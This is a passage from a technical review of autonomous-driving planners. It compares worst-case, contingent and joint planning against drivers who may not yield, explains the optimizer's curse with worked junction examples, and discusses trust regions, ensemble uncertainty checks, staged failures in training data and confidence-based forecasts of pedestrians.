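The codes stay fixed within each simulated future, so the number of combinations does not grow with the horizon. Step 4 is the worst-case objective, written in terms of rewards.

Villaflor and colleagues first tested the planner on a simulated car following another along a straight road. In half the runs, the lead car brakes hard at the last moment to stop just before the 70-metre mark, and in the other half it speeds up and keeps going. The following car cannot tell in advance which will happen. It earns reward for distance and loses 100 for a crash.

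| Planner | Average return | Runs without a crash |
|---|---|---|
| SPLT, worst response | 78.5 | 100% |
| SPLT, best response | 46.6 | 69% |
| Decision Transformer, highest recorded return as target | 28.5 | 50% |
| Decision Transformer, hand-tuned target | 73.4 | 100% |
| Trajectory Transformer, default search | 58.8 | 100% |
| Trajectory Transformer, more aggressive search | 67.3 | 92% |
| Best controller in the training data | 78.6 | 100% |

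The two SPLT rows give the clearest evidence because the planners differ only in whether they take the minimum or the maximum over world codes. Switching from the minimum to the maximum caused crashes in 31 per cent of runs. When its target was the highest recorded return, the Decision Transformer crashed every time the lead car braked. The Trajectory Transformer avoided crashes when its search discarded improbable sequences, but it then did little better than simply imitating the recorded driving, which scored 58.0.

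Villaflor and colleagues did not test averaging over world codes. Averaging would probably also have produced cautious driving here, because the lead car brakes half the time and the penalty for a crash is as large as the longest distance the car could cover.

The results are less clear in CARLA. On a benchmark with dense traffic in a town absent from the training data, SPLT completed 96.3 per cent of routes, compared with 92.0 per cent for the Decision Transformer with the highest target, 89.0 per cent for the Trajectory Transformer and 95.3 per cent for imitation alone. The best learned planner, which learns cautious estimates of each action's value, completed 99.0 per cent. On a harder benchmark with lane changes, SPLT had 1.9 collisions per kilometre, fewer than the Trajectory Transformer's 3.2 but more than the 1.7 of the Decision Transformer with the highest target. These tests mix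 many kinds of driving error, and perhaps few of their situations depend on another driver's choice.

### Turning and overtaking when the other driver may not yield

Rhinehart, He and colleagues (2021) built tests of such choices in CARLA for *Contingencies from Observations*. The robot car has to turn left across oncoming traffic, overtake a car that may speed up, or turn right into an occupied lane. It first decides whether to start the manoeuvre, which means entering the junction or the other lane. If it does, the other car either makes room or doesn't, and the robot then decides whether to finish. The training data include scripted drivers who waited, who finished safely, and who continued even though the other car had not yielded.

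The study compared planners by what each could optimise:

- The joint planner chooses one path for the robot and one for the other driver. It looks for a pair that reaches the robot's goal, satisfies any constraints and is probable under the learned model.
- The contingent planner chooses a rule for how the robot will react as the encounter unfolds. It scores the rule by averaging over the other driver's possible behaviour.
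- The fixed-forecast planner chooses one path for the robot and assumes that this path does not affect the other driver.
- The single-agent planner leaves the other car out of its model.

Each planner made 30 runs of each manoeuvre, at locations not used in training. The first number in the table is how many runs ended with the robot reaching its goal. The second is how many times it did so as quickly as an expert and without a near-collision.

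| Planner | Left turn | Overtaking | Right turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint | 30 / 9 | 29 / 12 | 23 / 9 |
| Contingent | 29 / 28 | 27 / 27 | 27 / 27 |
| Fixed forecast | 30 / 0 | 30 / 0 | 30 / 0 |
| Single-agent | 30 / 16 | 10 / 8 | 15 / 2 |

The joint planner tried to finish quickly every time, and according to Rhinehart and colleagues this led to a near-collision every time the other car did not yield. In left turns it had fewer fast, safe runs than the planner that left the other car out. Counting only arrivals would hide the problem, because the joint planner reached its goal slightly more often than the contingent planner in two of the three manoeuvres. The fixed-forecast planner always reached its goal but was never as fast as the expert. In left turns, for example, it always let the oncoming car pass first.

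The joint and contingent planners used the same trained model, so a poor predictor cannot explain the gap between them. Unlike the joint planner, the contingent planner averages over responses and can change course within its plan. The comparison does not show how much each difference contributes to the gap. Each test also involved only one other car, which followed the same kind of script as in the training data.

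A plan that branches on the response avoids the error because the choice of the robot's later move comes after the response and not together with it. Split the robot's path into a first move r₁ and a later move r₂, with the driver's response h in between. The joint planner minimises the cost over r₁, h and r₂ at once. The contingent planner instead computes

min over r₁ of E[ min over r₂ of c(r₁, h, r₂) ]

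where E is the average over the driver's responses to r₁. The planner may pick the best r₂ for each h, because the robot will have seen h by then, but it has to accept each h with its own probability. Suppose the car at the junction can creep forward at an extra cost of 1, then go if the driver yields, for a total of 2, or stop and wait if not, for a total of 5. If 90 per cent of drivers yield to a creeping car, the expected cost is 2.3. That is better than waiting (4) or entering regardless (10.9), and it is also what creeping will cost on average. The joint planner's figure of 1 for entering is not.

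A branching plan works only if the first move leaves room to stop and the driver's response becomes clear before the car has to commit. *CoPlanner* (2025) sets the branching time in advance. The robot follows the same short initial path in every forecast future, and its plans may differ only afterwards. *Cascaded consensus splitting for multi-branch contingency games* (2026) criticises earlier game-based planners for using a single branching time, which implies that everybody's intentions become clear at the same moment. It allows several branching times, although planning problems of this kind grow quickly with the number of people, their possible intentions and the length of the plan.

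### What worst-case planning costs

Planning for the worst response prevents this kind of optimism but can bring back the frozen robot problem. At the junction, a worst-case planner waits, at a cost of 4, even if 99.9 per cent of drivers yield and the expected cost of entering is only 1.1. It does not creep either, because creeping has a cost of 5 if the driver does not yield.

Planning for the worst case also lets a single bad forecast strongly influence the plan. Rhinehart and colleagues tried this objective with another predictor, which produced five possible paths for each car. The planner was so sensitive to errors in these paths that it often steered the car into situations unlike the training data. They instead reported results for a best-case version, which completed 9 of 30 runs quickly and safely in each manoeuvre.

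Morales and Ferreri (2026), in *Learning Side-by-Side Navigation for Personal Mobility Vehicles from Human Drivers*, compared several objectives. They simulated two self-driving powered chairs that travel side by side along a corridor so that their passengers can talk. Each chair scores every pairing of its own candidate paths with its partner's. The standard rule picks the pairing that is best for both chairs together. An optimistic rule assumes that the partner will do whatever is best for the chair doing the planning, and a worst-case rule assumes that the partner will do whatever is worst for it.

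Over 24 matched pairs of runs among obstacles, the worst-case rule lowered the progress score by 0.054, with a standard error of 0.034. For scale, the standard rule scored 0.87 in one direction of travel. In the other direction, the worst-case rule raised stalls from 0.08 to 0.42 per run, but the change over both directions was within the noise. The optimistic rule made no measurable difference to progress, stalls or contact with obstacles. That result does not apply to strangers in a corridor, because both chairs ran the same software and had the same target formation. When one planner, or two copies of it, controls everybody involved, everybody will follow the jointly chosen path.

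A third comparison by Morales and Ferreri shows that yielding too readily can also cause stalls. When each chair used a rule predicting that its partner would take a contested gap, both held back, and stalls in one direction rose from none to 0.42 per run.

Villaflor, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Tractable Joint Prediction and Planning over Discrete Behavior Modes for Urban Driving*, replaced SPLT's worst case with an average. Their planner draws other drivers' responses at random rather than choosing them. It simulates eight ways of driving, each against eight sets of responses, and picks the one with the highest average reward. In 200 simulated merges into dense traffic, it succeeded 96.5 per cent of the time and got stuck 2.2 per cent. The same model with fixed forecasts succeeded 78.3 per cent of the time and got stuck 20.5 per cent. That leaves about 1 per cent for crashes in both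 cases, so the extra merges did not bring more collisions. The study did not include a worst-case version, and the simulator's traffic controller drove the other cars in both the training data and the tests.

An average over a few draws can also include only the best case by chance. If one driver in ten fails to yield, 43 per cent of sets of eight independent draws contain no such driver, and entering then scores 1. *Vec-QMDP* (2026) addresses this by drawing hazardous intentions more often than they are believed to occur and giving each one less weight. If each draw had a 50 per cent chance of showing a driver who did not yield, each such driver would count 0.2 times and each yielding driver 1.8 times. The expected score would still be 10.9, but fewer than one set in 200 would contain no driver who failed to yield.

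*Hope for the Best, Prepare for the Worst* (2026) uses the worst case as a safety requirement instead of a score. The car's plan must remain safe whatever feasible action other vehicles take, including vehicles hidden from view, and the planner minimises its objective function among the plans that meet this requirement. At the junction, this would rule out entering regardless of what other vehicles do, but would permit creeping forward if the car could always stop in time. How cautious the planner is depends on which actions count as feasible. Few plans will pass if those actions include a driver swerving into a stopped car.

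### Joint planning since 2023

Joint optimisation remains in use, generally with some limit on how far the planner can move other people. Chen, Veer and colleagues (2023), in *Interactive Joint Planning for Autonomous Vehicles*, call unlimited control over other road users "obviously naive". Their planner starts from a forecast made without the robot's plan. It then adjusts everybody's path together, and adds a cost when another road user departs from the forecast, accelerates or moves jerkily. In simplified form it minimises

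ηₑ × (robot's tracking error and effort) + ηₒ × (others' departure from forecast and effort)

subject to limits that keep the vehicles apart. The weights ηₑ and ηₒ determine how selfish the robot is, and Chen and colleagues set them by hand.

This cost term penalizes large concessions, but it does not measure how likely they are. At the junction, entering lowers the robot's cost by 3 units. The planner enters if the approaching driver's braking adds less than 3 units, regardless of whether four in ten drivers would brake or nine in ten. When the predictor offers several forecasts, the planner also ignores their probabilities and keeps the solution with the lowest cost. Chen and colleagues did this because the probabilities were usually poor, and they left a better method to future work.

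Joint planning may not always be the more dangerous choice. In their test on 50 nuPlan scenes, the joint planner scored 0.95 for avoiding collisions that were its own fault, while a version that treated the forecasts as fixed scored 0.66. Chen and colleagues suspect that the fixed forecasts often left no feasible path among several nearby cars, and that the planner then overreacted. They attribute the joint planner's few collisions to other cars that did not yield while turning or changing lanes, and think the simulator was wrong to blame the robot. The same collisions could happen if the joint planner had counted on those cars to yield, but the results do not include its forecasts for those cases.

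Zheng, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion-Based Planning for Autonomous Driving with Flexible Guidance*, generate the paths of the robot car and its ten nearest neighbours as a single array. Their model is a diffusion model, which starts from random noise and refines it in steps. Generating the paths together is not optimistic in itself, since an unguided sample only imitates how recorded drivers moved together. The risk comes from guidance, an optional adjustment that steers each step towards lower values of an energy E. For collision avoidance, E rises as the robot and a neighbour come closer. The guided model aims at the distribution

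p(r, h) ∝ q(r, h) × exp(−E(r, h))

where q is the distribution the model learned. This favours joint futures without collisions, including those that are free of collisions only because the neighbour makes way. Suppose the unguided model enters the junction in half of its samples, the driver yields in 90 per cent of those, and a collision has an energy of 5. After reweighting, the car still enters in 47 per cent of samples, but the driver now yields in 99.9 per cent of them.

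The published formula computes the adjustment over the whole array, and Zheng and colleagues do not say that they leave the neighbours' paths unchanged. Guidance also moves the robot. In one of their scenes, collision guidance alone sends the car off the road to avoid a vehicle approaching from behind. Limiting the adjustment to the robot's row of the array would stop guidance from moving the neighbours directly. *Predictive Planner for Autonomous Driving with Consistency Models* (2025) also generates everyone's paths together, but its stated constraints, such as reaching the goal and respecting control limits, apply only to the robot's path.

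Game-theoretic planners also compute everybody's paths together, but each person's path has to serve that person's own aims, so the planner cannot simply assign a driver the path that suits the robot. In *Fast and Scalable Game-Theoretic Trajectory Planning with Intentional Uncertainties* (2025), the robot car crosses ahead of another car or behind it, depending on its estimate of how likely the other driver is to yield or rush. The planner can still be wrong about what the driver wants, and the review *Contingency Planning for Safety-Critical Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes planners of this type as highly sensitive to the cost functions they assume for other people. A game can also have several stable outcomes. At the junction, "the robot goes and the driver yields" and "the driver goes and the robot waits" may both be stable, and a planner that always selected the one best for the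 robot would again be assuming the best case.

Several other recent planners, including *Active Interaction-Aware Model Predictive Path Integral via Ego-Conditioned Generative Predictions*, optimise only the robot's movements. *Bridging Predictive Uncertainty and Safe Action* (2026) adjusts the robot's controls against a set of sampled futures generated from past movements and the map. *CoPlanner* looks for a robot plan that works across several futures, but its shared opening segment includes everyone's movements. A planner that compared such segments by score alone would still be choosing other people's first moves.

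## How the search for the best plan finds the predictor's errors

A planner that averages over people's responses and chooses only the robot's own movements can still pick an over-optimistic plan. All its predicted scores are somewhat wrong, and a plan can rank first because it is good or because the predictor overestimates its score. The winning score is therefore too high on average, even if the errors for any given plan average to zero.

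Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse*. They studied decision analysis, in which an analyst estimates the value of several options and recommends the one with the highest estimate. Anyone who always follows such recommendations should expect the results to fall short of the estimates on average, even if each estimate is unbiased.

### The size of the effect

In the simplest case, there are n plans that are all equally good. Each predicted score is the true score plus an independent error from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. On average, the winning score exceeds the true one by the expected value of the largest error:

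E[largest of n errors] = ∫ z × n φ(z) Φ(z)ⁿ⁻¹ dz

Here φ(z) is the normal density at z, and Φ(z)ⁿ⁻¹ is the probability that the other n − 1 errors are all smaller than z.

| Equally good plans | Average excess in the winning score (standard deviations) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56 |
| 3 | 0.85 |
| 10 | 1.54 |
| 100 | 2.51 |

*Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) reprints Smith and Winkler's values of the excess for up to ten options. The value for 100 options is about 2.51, half the expected gap of 5.015 between the largest and smallest of 100 normal draws given in *Calculating the expected range of normal samples* (2026). The excess is about 3.6 for 4,096 plans, according to an approximation from the same source. Schmerling and colleagues' lane-swapping planner compares that many plans in each cycle.

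The excess does harm when the planner compares the winning plan with a safer alternative. Suppose the approaching driver yields to 95 per cent of cars that enter the junction. With the first set of junction costs (1 for a successful entry, 100 for a failed one, 4 for waiting), entering has a true expected cost of about 6, so the robot should wait. The predicted yield rate has a random error with a standard deviation of two percentage points, which shifts the predicted cost by about 2. If the planner considers only one way of entering, its predicted cost falls below 4 about 16 per cent of the time. If it considers ten ways with independent errors, at least one falls below 4 about 83 per cent of the time, so the planner usually chooses to enter even though the predictor is no less accurate than before.

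However, errors for similar plans are rarely independent. A predictor that overrates one driver's willingness to yield will probably overrate it for all ten ways of entering. Smith and Winkler expected such positive correlation to weaken the effect. If the ten errors were identical, the figure would return to 16 per cent. For real planners, it lies between that and the figure for independent errors.

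The effect also weakens as the options' true values get further apart. Smith and Winkler considered three options with equally spaced true values and errors of standard deviation 1. Their correction to the paper (2007) puts the average excess at 0.85 when the options are equal, 0.54 when they are 1 apart, 0.21 when they are 2 apart and 0.07 when they are 3 apart. The original paper gave only 0.22 for a spacing of 1. A planner that generates hundreds of slight variations on one manoeuvre is closer to the case of equal options.

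### Two propositions about overestimation and regret

Qu and colleagues state the problem for their driving planner, SAFER, in two propositions that apply to any planner of this type. Let V(a) be the predicted score of plan a and T(a) its true expected score, where higher is better. The predictor's error is e(a) = V(a) − T(a). The chosen plan has the highest V, and the best plan has the highest T. The regret, T(best) − T(chosen), is the true expected score the planner loses by not choosing the best plan.

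The first proposition assumes a fixed list of candidates and a predictor whose error for each of them averages zero over different training data and training runs. Then

E[e(chosen)] ≥ E[T(best) − T(chosen)] ≥ 0

In words, the planner overestimates its own choice, on average by at least as much as it loses through that choice. The proof has four steps:

1. The planner takes the plan with the highest predicted score, so V(chosen) is at least V(best) every time.
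2. Only the true scores determine which plan is best, so the best plan is the same in every training run. Its error averages zero, so V(best) averages T(best).
3. The average of V(chosen) is therefore at least T(best).
4. Subtracting the average of T(chosen) from both sides leaves the chosen plan's average error on the left and the average regret on the right. Regret cannot be negative, because no plan has a higher true score than the best one.

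The second proposition holds for any predictor, including a biased one:

0 ≤ T(best) − T(chosen) ≤ e(chosen) − e(best) ≤ |e(chosen)| + |e(best)|

To prove this, we can write each true score as V − e, so the regret becomes [V(best) − V(chosen)] + e(chosen) − e(best). The bracket is zero or negative because the planner chose the highest V, so leaving it out never lowers the total. The last inequality holds because the difference between two numbers is at most the sum of their absolute values.

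In the first junction example, the predictor made entering look 7.92 units better than it was, and its estimate for waiting was correct. The regret was 6.9, just under the bound.

The second proposition implies that a predictor can be badly wrong about hundreds of plans without harm if it is accurate about the best plan and the chosen one. But the search tends to choose a plan whose score is too high. The first proposition assumes a predictor with no average bias, but the future leaks and hidden common causes described earlier make assertive plans look too good on average, and the search then adds to that error.

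A more thorough search does not solve the problem. Qu and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, their search would converge on the plan with the highest predicted score if it could draw unlimited samples. All the remaining regret would then come from the predictor.

### Why unfamiliar plans tend to win

So far we have assumed that the errors are equally large for every plan. In practice they are larger for plans that recorded drivers rarely or never tried, which gives those plans an advantage in the search. Suppose twenty plans are equally good and their errors are independent. If the errors have a standard deviation of 0.5 for the ten familiar plans and 2 for the ten unfamiliar ones, an unfamiliar plan will have the highest predicted score about 98 per cent of the time.

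The errors are larger partly because there are few recordings. If the true yield rate is 90 per cent, an estimate of it has a standard error of 0.3 percentage points with 10,000 recordings and 9.5 points with ten. At the junction, these correspond to errors of about 0.3 and 9 cost units.

When there are no recordings of a plan, the forecast depends on how the network extrapolates from other plans, and there is no reason to expect its errors to average zero. Qu and colleagues' examples of such plans are braking later and pulling out earlier than competent drivers do. The recordings nearest to these plans mostly end safely, so the extrapolation is likely to be optimistic.

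Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025) show an extreme case in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*. They trained a world model on images of a simulated car that had to avoid two areas, but the data did not include the car entering one of them. When they used the model to predict the outcome of a plan that led into that area, the predicted car jumped to a safe position outside it, so a planner would have rated the plan as safe.

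According to the survey *World Models* (2026), a single neural network tends to be overconfident about inputs unlike its training data. Its confidence may therefore give no sign that a prediction is wrong.

Smith and Winkler proposed a Bayesian correction, which treats each score as a noisy measurement and moves it towards a prior estimate. If true scores are normally distributed around m with standard deviation s, and a plan's error has standard deviation σ, its corrected score is

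m + (V − m) × s² / (s² + σ²)

With s = 1, a familiar plan with σ = 0.5 keeps 80 per cent of the amount by which it scores above m, while an unfamiliar plan with σ = 2 keeps 20 per cent. If the unfamiliar plan first scores 3 above m and the familiar plan 1 above m, their corrected scores are 0.6 and 0.8 above m, so the familiar plan now ranks higher. Choosing by corrected scores removes the curse if the assumed distributions are right. Ben-Haim asks where those distributions come from, which is hardest to answer for plans that nobody has driven. Robot planners mostly use less exact restraints.

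### One forecast for each driving intent

One such restraint keeps the search near plans for which the predictor has made a forecast. *INTERACT*, a planner from Bosch and two German universities, rests on the assumption that other road users react mainly to what a car is trying to do, such as merging early, and much less to its exact path. If so, one forecast can serve a whole family of similar plans. The planner works as follows:

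1. It builds candidate paths along the route and the neighbouring lanes, each at five target speeds. From these it selects five "anchors", starting with the highest-scoring candidate and adding others that lie as far apart as possible. Each anchor lasts four seconds and represents one intent.
2. It queries the predictor once for each anchor and gets one forecast of the surrounding traffic.
3. It refines each anchor against that forecast. It draws 24 variations of the acceleration and steering commands, centres the next draw on the best six, and repeats this for ten rounds.
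4. It executes the refined plan with the highest score.

During refinement, a variation u of anchor i receives the value

Jᵢ(u) = S(u, forecast i) − λ × (average distance in metres between u and anchor i)

S combines collisions, time-to-collision, progress, comfort and staying on the road. The distance term creates a trust region, a zone around a known plan where the planner treats the forecast as valid. The limit is soft because a variation may move further from the known plan if its score improves enough. HYPE, described earlier, also penalises distance from the plan its forecast is based on.

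The planner does not make a new forecast after each of the ten rounds of search because doing so would take about 1.7 seconds in total. The predictor takes 17.2 milliseconds for each half-second step, or about 0.17 seconds for its usual five-second forecast.

### What happens without the trust region

The researchers tested INTERACT in nuPlan on the Test14-hard and InterPlan-LC scenes, with simulated traffic that responds to the car. Test14-hard contains, for each of 14 scene types, the 20 scenes on which the rule-based planner PDM-Closed scored worst. InterPlan-LC contains 30 lane changes in light, medium and heavy traffic.

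Removing the penalty (λ = 0) raised progress on Test14-hard by 4.0 points, but compliance with the benchmark's time-to-collision limit fell by 6.3 points there and by 6.7 points, or two of the 30 scenes, on interPlan-LC. The optimizer had found plans that looked faster and safe against a fixed forecast, but the simulated traffic did not move as forecast. Compared with the standard setting (λ = 0.1), a heavier penalty (λ = 0.5) reduced progress on Test14-hard by 2.5 points and did not improve safety further.

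This is direct evidence that a search can exploit forecasts outside the range where they apply. It does not show how many of the unsafe plans relied on someone yielding, because the researchers did not compare the forecasts with what each driver did.

The table shows how other changes affected the results. The first row gives the full system's results, and the other rows give the difference from the first row in points.

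| Version | Test14-hard: score | Time-to-collision | Progress | InterPlan-LC: score | Time-to-collision | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 85.35 | 89.71 | 85.10 | 89.07 | 100.00 | 80.34 |
| No anchors | −13.35 | −10.00 | −4.17 | −12.19 | −3.33 | +4.09 |
| No refinement | −2.92 | +2.94 | −7.40 | −4.95 | −3.33 | −6.60 |
| Benchmark's stepwise score in the search | −2.19 | −3.31 | −1.16 | −3.07 | −6.67 | −2.22 |
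| Forecasts that ignore the robot's plan | +0.14 | +0.74 | 0.00 | −4.36 | 0.00 | −6.12 |
| Everyone keeps a constant velocity | −1.24 | −1.47 | −0.19 | −3.79 | −3.33 | −2.05 |

Anchors matter most. On Test14-hard, the unrefined anchors made less progress but kept the time-to-collision limit more often, which suggests that optimising gives up some safety margin for progress even inside the trust region. Increasing the number of anchors from one to five improved the score on both sets. With more than five, the car made slightly more progress on Test14-hard but caused more collisions. The researchers attribute this to riskier manoeuvres among the extra anchors. The optimizer's curse would produce the same pattern, because more candidates give the planner more chances to pick an overrated one.

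Conditioning the forecasts on the robot's plan made almost no difference on Test14-hard, where forecasts that ignored the plan scored 0.14 points higher. In lane changes, conditioning added 4.36 points. The gain came from the car making more progress, with no change in collisions or time-to-collision compliance, but these 30 scenes are too few to reveal a rare failure to yield. A constant-velocity forecast also did slightly better in lane changes than the learned forecast that ignored the plan.

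Among the planners compared, INTERACT scored highest on four sets:

| Scenes | INTERACT | Best other planner |
|---|---|---|
| Test14-hard | 85.28 | 83.00 |
| Dynamic-10 (200 interactive scenes) | 94.65 | 91.50 |
| InterPlan-LC | 89.07 | 84.53 |
| InterPlan-full (335 hand-made scenes) | 79.11 | 71.31 |

It came second on two general sets, Val14 (93.18 against 94.19) and Test14-random (92.48 against 93.01). On the usual subset of 80 interPlan scenes it scored 58.29, while TerraZero, a driving policy trained by self-play, scored 70.87.

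A trust region keeps the planner from choosing plans far from every anchor, even when they are better. It also doesn't correct errors in the forecast for the anchor itself. If the anchor is an early merge and the predictor wrongly predicts that a driver will make room for it, the penalty keeps the plan close to that merge.

INTERACT sets λ to zero for an anchor that collides in its own forecast, so that the search can find a plan that avoids the collision. The refined plan may then end up far from the anchor, where the forecast is least reliable, and the final choice between plans does not include the distance penalty. Running one more forecast for the five refined plans would add about 0.17 seconds and show whether the predicted reactions had changed.

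### Detecting plans unlike the training data

Software can also try to detect unreliable forecasts instead of limiting distance from an anchor. The usual method is to train several networks, called an ensemble, on the same data from different random starting points and measure how far their forecasts differ. The forecasts tend to be similar where the networks have had many examples and to differ where they have had few.

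The measure has to separate disagreement between networks from chance. If two networks both give a driver a 50 per cent chance of yielding, the outcome is uncertain but the networks agree. If one gives 0 and the other 100 per cent, their average is also 50, but at least one of them is wrong. Seo and colleagues compute the uncertainty of the combined forecast and subtract the average uncertainty of the individual forecasts. If the driver can only yield or not yield, the result is zero for the first pair and one bit for the second.

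Their method, UNISafe, also needs a threshold above which a prediction counts as unfamiliar. They use held-out recordings to set it so that at least a chosen share of familiar predictions, for example 95 per cent, falls below it. This limits false alarms but cannot guarantee that the detector catches unfamiliar cases, because the held-out recordings contain none. UNISafe treats every prediction above the threshold as a failure, as it does known hazards, and steers the robot away from situations that lead to either. If the threshold is too low, the robot becomes overcautious. The hardware tests used a robot arm on tasks including the block game Jenga, so they provide no evidence about whether people yield.

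UNISafe checks the current situation and the planned action together, because a predicted future can look ordinary even when it is unfounded. The jumping car, for example, ended up in a normal position. At a junction, a forecast in which the approaching driver brakes also looks like thousands of recordings, so a check of the forecast alone would pass it.

*On complementing end-to-end human behavior predictors with planning* (Sun, Jia and Dragan, 2021) compared ways of detecting unfamiliar driving situations. When a detector flagged one, the software switched from the learned predictor to one that models people as planning their own movements. Ensembles and models of the training data could be unreliable detectors. A simple classifier that looked for telltale faults in the predicted trajectories did surprisingly well, though a plausible but wrong prediction that someone will yield might have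 no such fault. The fallback predictor is steadier in unfamiliar situations but misses important influences on what people do.

An ensemble can detect a lack of data, but its networks share any bias in the recordings they were all trained on. In the earlier example with the missing cue, every network would learn that drivers yield 87.5 per cent of the time, although the rate for a robot is 57.5 per cent. The networks would agree, so the detector would not flag the error.

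### Penalties for uncertainty

A planner can also add κ times the disagreement to a plan's cost, instead of using the disagreement as an alarm. Suppose five networks put the chance that the driver yields to an entering car at 100, 99, 99, 98 and 94 per cent. The average is 98 per cent, which gives entering a predicted cost of 2.98, lower than the cost of waiting, which is 4. The five forecasts have a standard deviation of about two percentage points, or about 2 cost units. Any κ above roughly 0.5 therefore raises the cost of entering above 4, and the robot waits.

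*Model-Predictive Policy Learning with Uncertainty Regularization for Driving in Dense Traffic* (2019) brought this kind of penalty to automated driving. Another approach uses the uncertainty as a constraint, so that the planner may choose only plans that are safe with a required probability. The survey *World Models* describes one such method.

Qu and colleagues object that such methods keep the robot where its model is already reliable, so it cannot improve on the recorded driving. In a busy merge where the only workable plan is unusual, a heavy penalty would leave the robot waiting, bringing back the frozen robot problem. A light penalty fails to prevent the errors it was meant to stop, and researchers have to choose the weight without knowing how large those errors are.

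### Staged failures

By contrast, SAFER extends the data to cover the plans that a search is likely to try. Besides adding the noise and scripted mistakes described earlier, Qu and colleagues ran 13 partly trained driving programs in CARLA. The programs had stopped training at different stages, so they made mistakes typical of different skill levels, such as braking late and running red lights. At every moment, an expert program recorded what it would have done instead.

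The expert program had 1,669 collisions in 10 million 0.1-second time steps. The half-trained programs had 28,629 collisions in about as many steps. The full collection contained 22 million steps and 30,566 collisions, so the world model could learn from many examples of what follows a mistake.

Qu and colleagues did not train a version without the staged failures, so how much those failures contributed on their own is unknown. Results from other methods suggest that the data alone do not determine how well a system drives. On an extended version of the same collection, DreamerV3, which learns a driving policy inside its world model, scored 0.82 for driving, close to SAFER's 0.80. TD-MPC2, which plans with its model as SAFER does, scored 0.43 and got stuck in 53 per cent of its runs.

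Staging failures in simulation avoids real crashes but provides no direct evidence of how people respond. If CARLA's simulated drivers brake for a reckless car more readily than people would, the model will learn to overestimate how readily people brake.

### A price on predicted collisions

SAFER's planner scores 135 candidates in each of two rounds. It lowers each score by 50 times the average of the risk head's 16 collision probabilities. Because these probabilities are cumulative, a collision predicted with certainty at the first step lowers the score by 50 points, while one at the ninth step lowers it by 25.

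Qu and colleagues compared versions of the system on 76 routes, with three runs per route. The driving score combines route completion with deductions for collisions and traffic violations. Collision rates are per 100 kilometres.

| Version | Driving score | Share of route completed | Vehicle collisions | Pedestrian collisions | Runs that got stuck |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation of the expert, no search | 0.647 | 0.921 | 27.9 | 19.5 | 14.9% |
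| Search without collision penalty | 0.620 | 0.965 | 31.7 | 20.6 | 7.0% |
| Search with collision penalty | 0.702 | 0.978 | 28.3 | 12.7 | 4.8% |
| Also updates its predictions of movement from its own driving | 0.719 | 0.959 | 22.7 | 14.7 | 8.3% |
| Also updates its reward and risk predictions | 0.768 | 0.967 | 20.6 | 8.8 | 6.6% |
| Retrained with more staged failures | 0.801 | 0.950 | 16.0 | 5.5 | 11.0% |

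Search without the collision penalty did no better overall than imitation. The car completed more of each route and got stuck less often, but it ran 5.7 red lights per 100 kilometres instead of 1.3. INTERACT likewise made more progress but was less safe without its trust region. Adding the collision penalty raised the driving score by 0.082 (95 per cent interval 0.034 to 0.131). Most of the gain came from fewer collisions with pedestrians, and the car did not become more hesitant.

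The penalty can prevent only collisions that the risk head predicts. When Qu and colleagues replayed recorded collisions, the head gave 95 to 97 per cent of them a probability above one half during the last second before impact. It raised no false alarms in 4,500 decisions on collision-free driving. But it predicted only about one in twenty of the finished system's own collisions. Some of the difference arises because the replayed collisions came from the training data. Selection probably accounts for much of the rest. The planner avoids plans that the head rates as dangerous, so the remaining collisions are mostly ones the head missed.

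Learning from the planner's own driving addresses this more directly, because it reveals the error of the chosen plan. After a million further steps, about 28 hours of simulated driving, the driving score rose by another 0.066. The improvement did not carry over to the two towns where the planner had never driven. This kind of learning also reveals little about good plans that the planner underrates and so never tries, although errors on those plans count equally in the second proposition.

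The last row of the table is the closest SAFER comes to a test of staged failures. Qu and colleagues added 6.5 million steps, including scenes in which pedestrians step into the car's path, then retrained the system. Collisions fell, but the car got stuck in 11.0 per cent of runs, up from 6.6. The driving score rose by 0.033, which was within the margin of error.

In MetaDrive scenes where a second vehicle followed a path chosen to cause a collision, SAFER completed 74.5 per cent of the road, more than any other method. But it crashed in 31.4 per cent of these scenes, compared with 25.1 per cent for CurricuVLM, the method with the fewest crashes.

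## Revising the forecast when a person does not yield

A robot carries out its plan one short step at a time, so it can sometimes detect a wrong forecast before the plan does harm. Suppose the car enters the junction because the predictor forecasts that the approaching driver will brake. If the driver keeps the same speed, the car may still have room to stop. This check comes after the robot has started to move, unlike detecting unfamiliar plans. But it does not depend on what caused the error, so it can also catch a bias that all the networks in an ensemble share.

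Replanning alone may not correct the forecast. If the software queries the same predictor again, the new forecast may show the driver braking a little later and harder. The software also has to treat the driver's failure to brake as evidence against the forecast.

### Wider forecasts for people who behave unexpectedly

Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018), in *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions*, built such a correction for a small quadcopter flying around a walking person. It works as follows:

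1. The model assumes that a person at position x is walking to a known goal g. It scores each possible step u by Q(x, u) = −|u| − |x + u − g|, which is highest for steps that lie on a direct route.
2. It turns the scores into probabilities, with P(u | x, β) proportional to exp(β × Q(x, u)). If β is large, the person almost always takes a direct route. If β is 0, every step is equally likely.
3. The software observes the person's actual step and applies Bayes' rule to about ten possible values of β. The new probability of each value is proportional to its old probability times P(u | x, β).
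4. Between observations, it moves these probabilities slightly towards equality, so that older behaviour counts for less.
5. It forecasts the person's position under every β and averages the forecasts by their current probabilities. When low values of β have become probable, the forecast covers a wider area.
6. The planner rejects any path point where the chance of a collision exceeds 1 per cent.

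Earlier work used β to measure how rational a person is. Fisac and colleagues instead treat it as confidence in the model, because a person who walks around an obstacle the robot cannot see is behaving sensibly, even if the model did not predict it.

An invented example shows how strongly one observation can count. A person stands five metres from the goal and can take a one-metre step in any of four directions:

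| Step | Probability if β = 10 | Probability if β = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Towards the goal | 99.997% | 26% |
| Left | 0.002% | 25% |
| Right | 0.002% | 25% |
| Away from the goal | almost 0 | 24% |

If both values of β are equally probable at first, one step to the left cuts the probability of β = 10 to below 0.01 per cent, while one step towards the goal raises it only to 79 per cent. Shorter steps provide less evidence, so a ten-centimetre step to the left would lower the probability only to 44 per cent.

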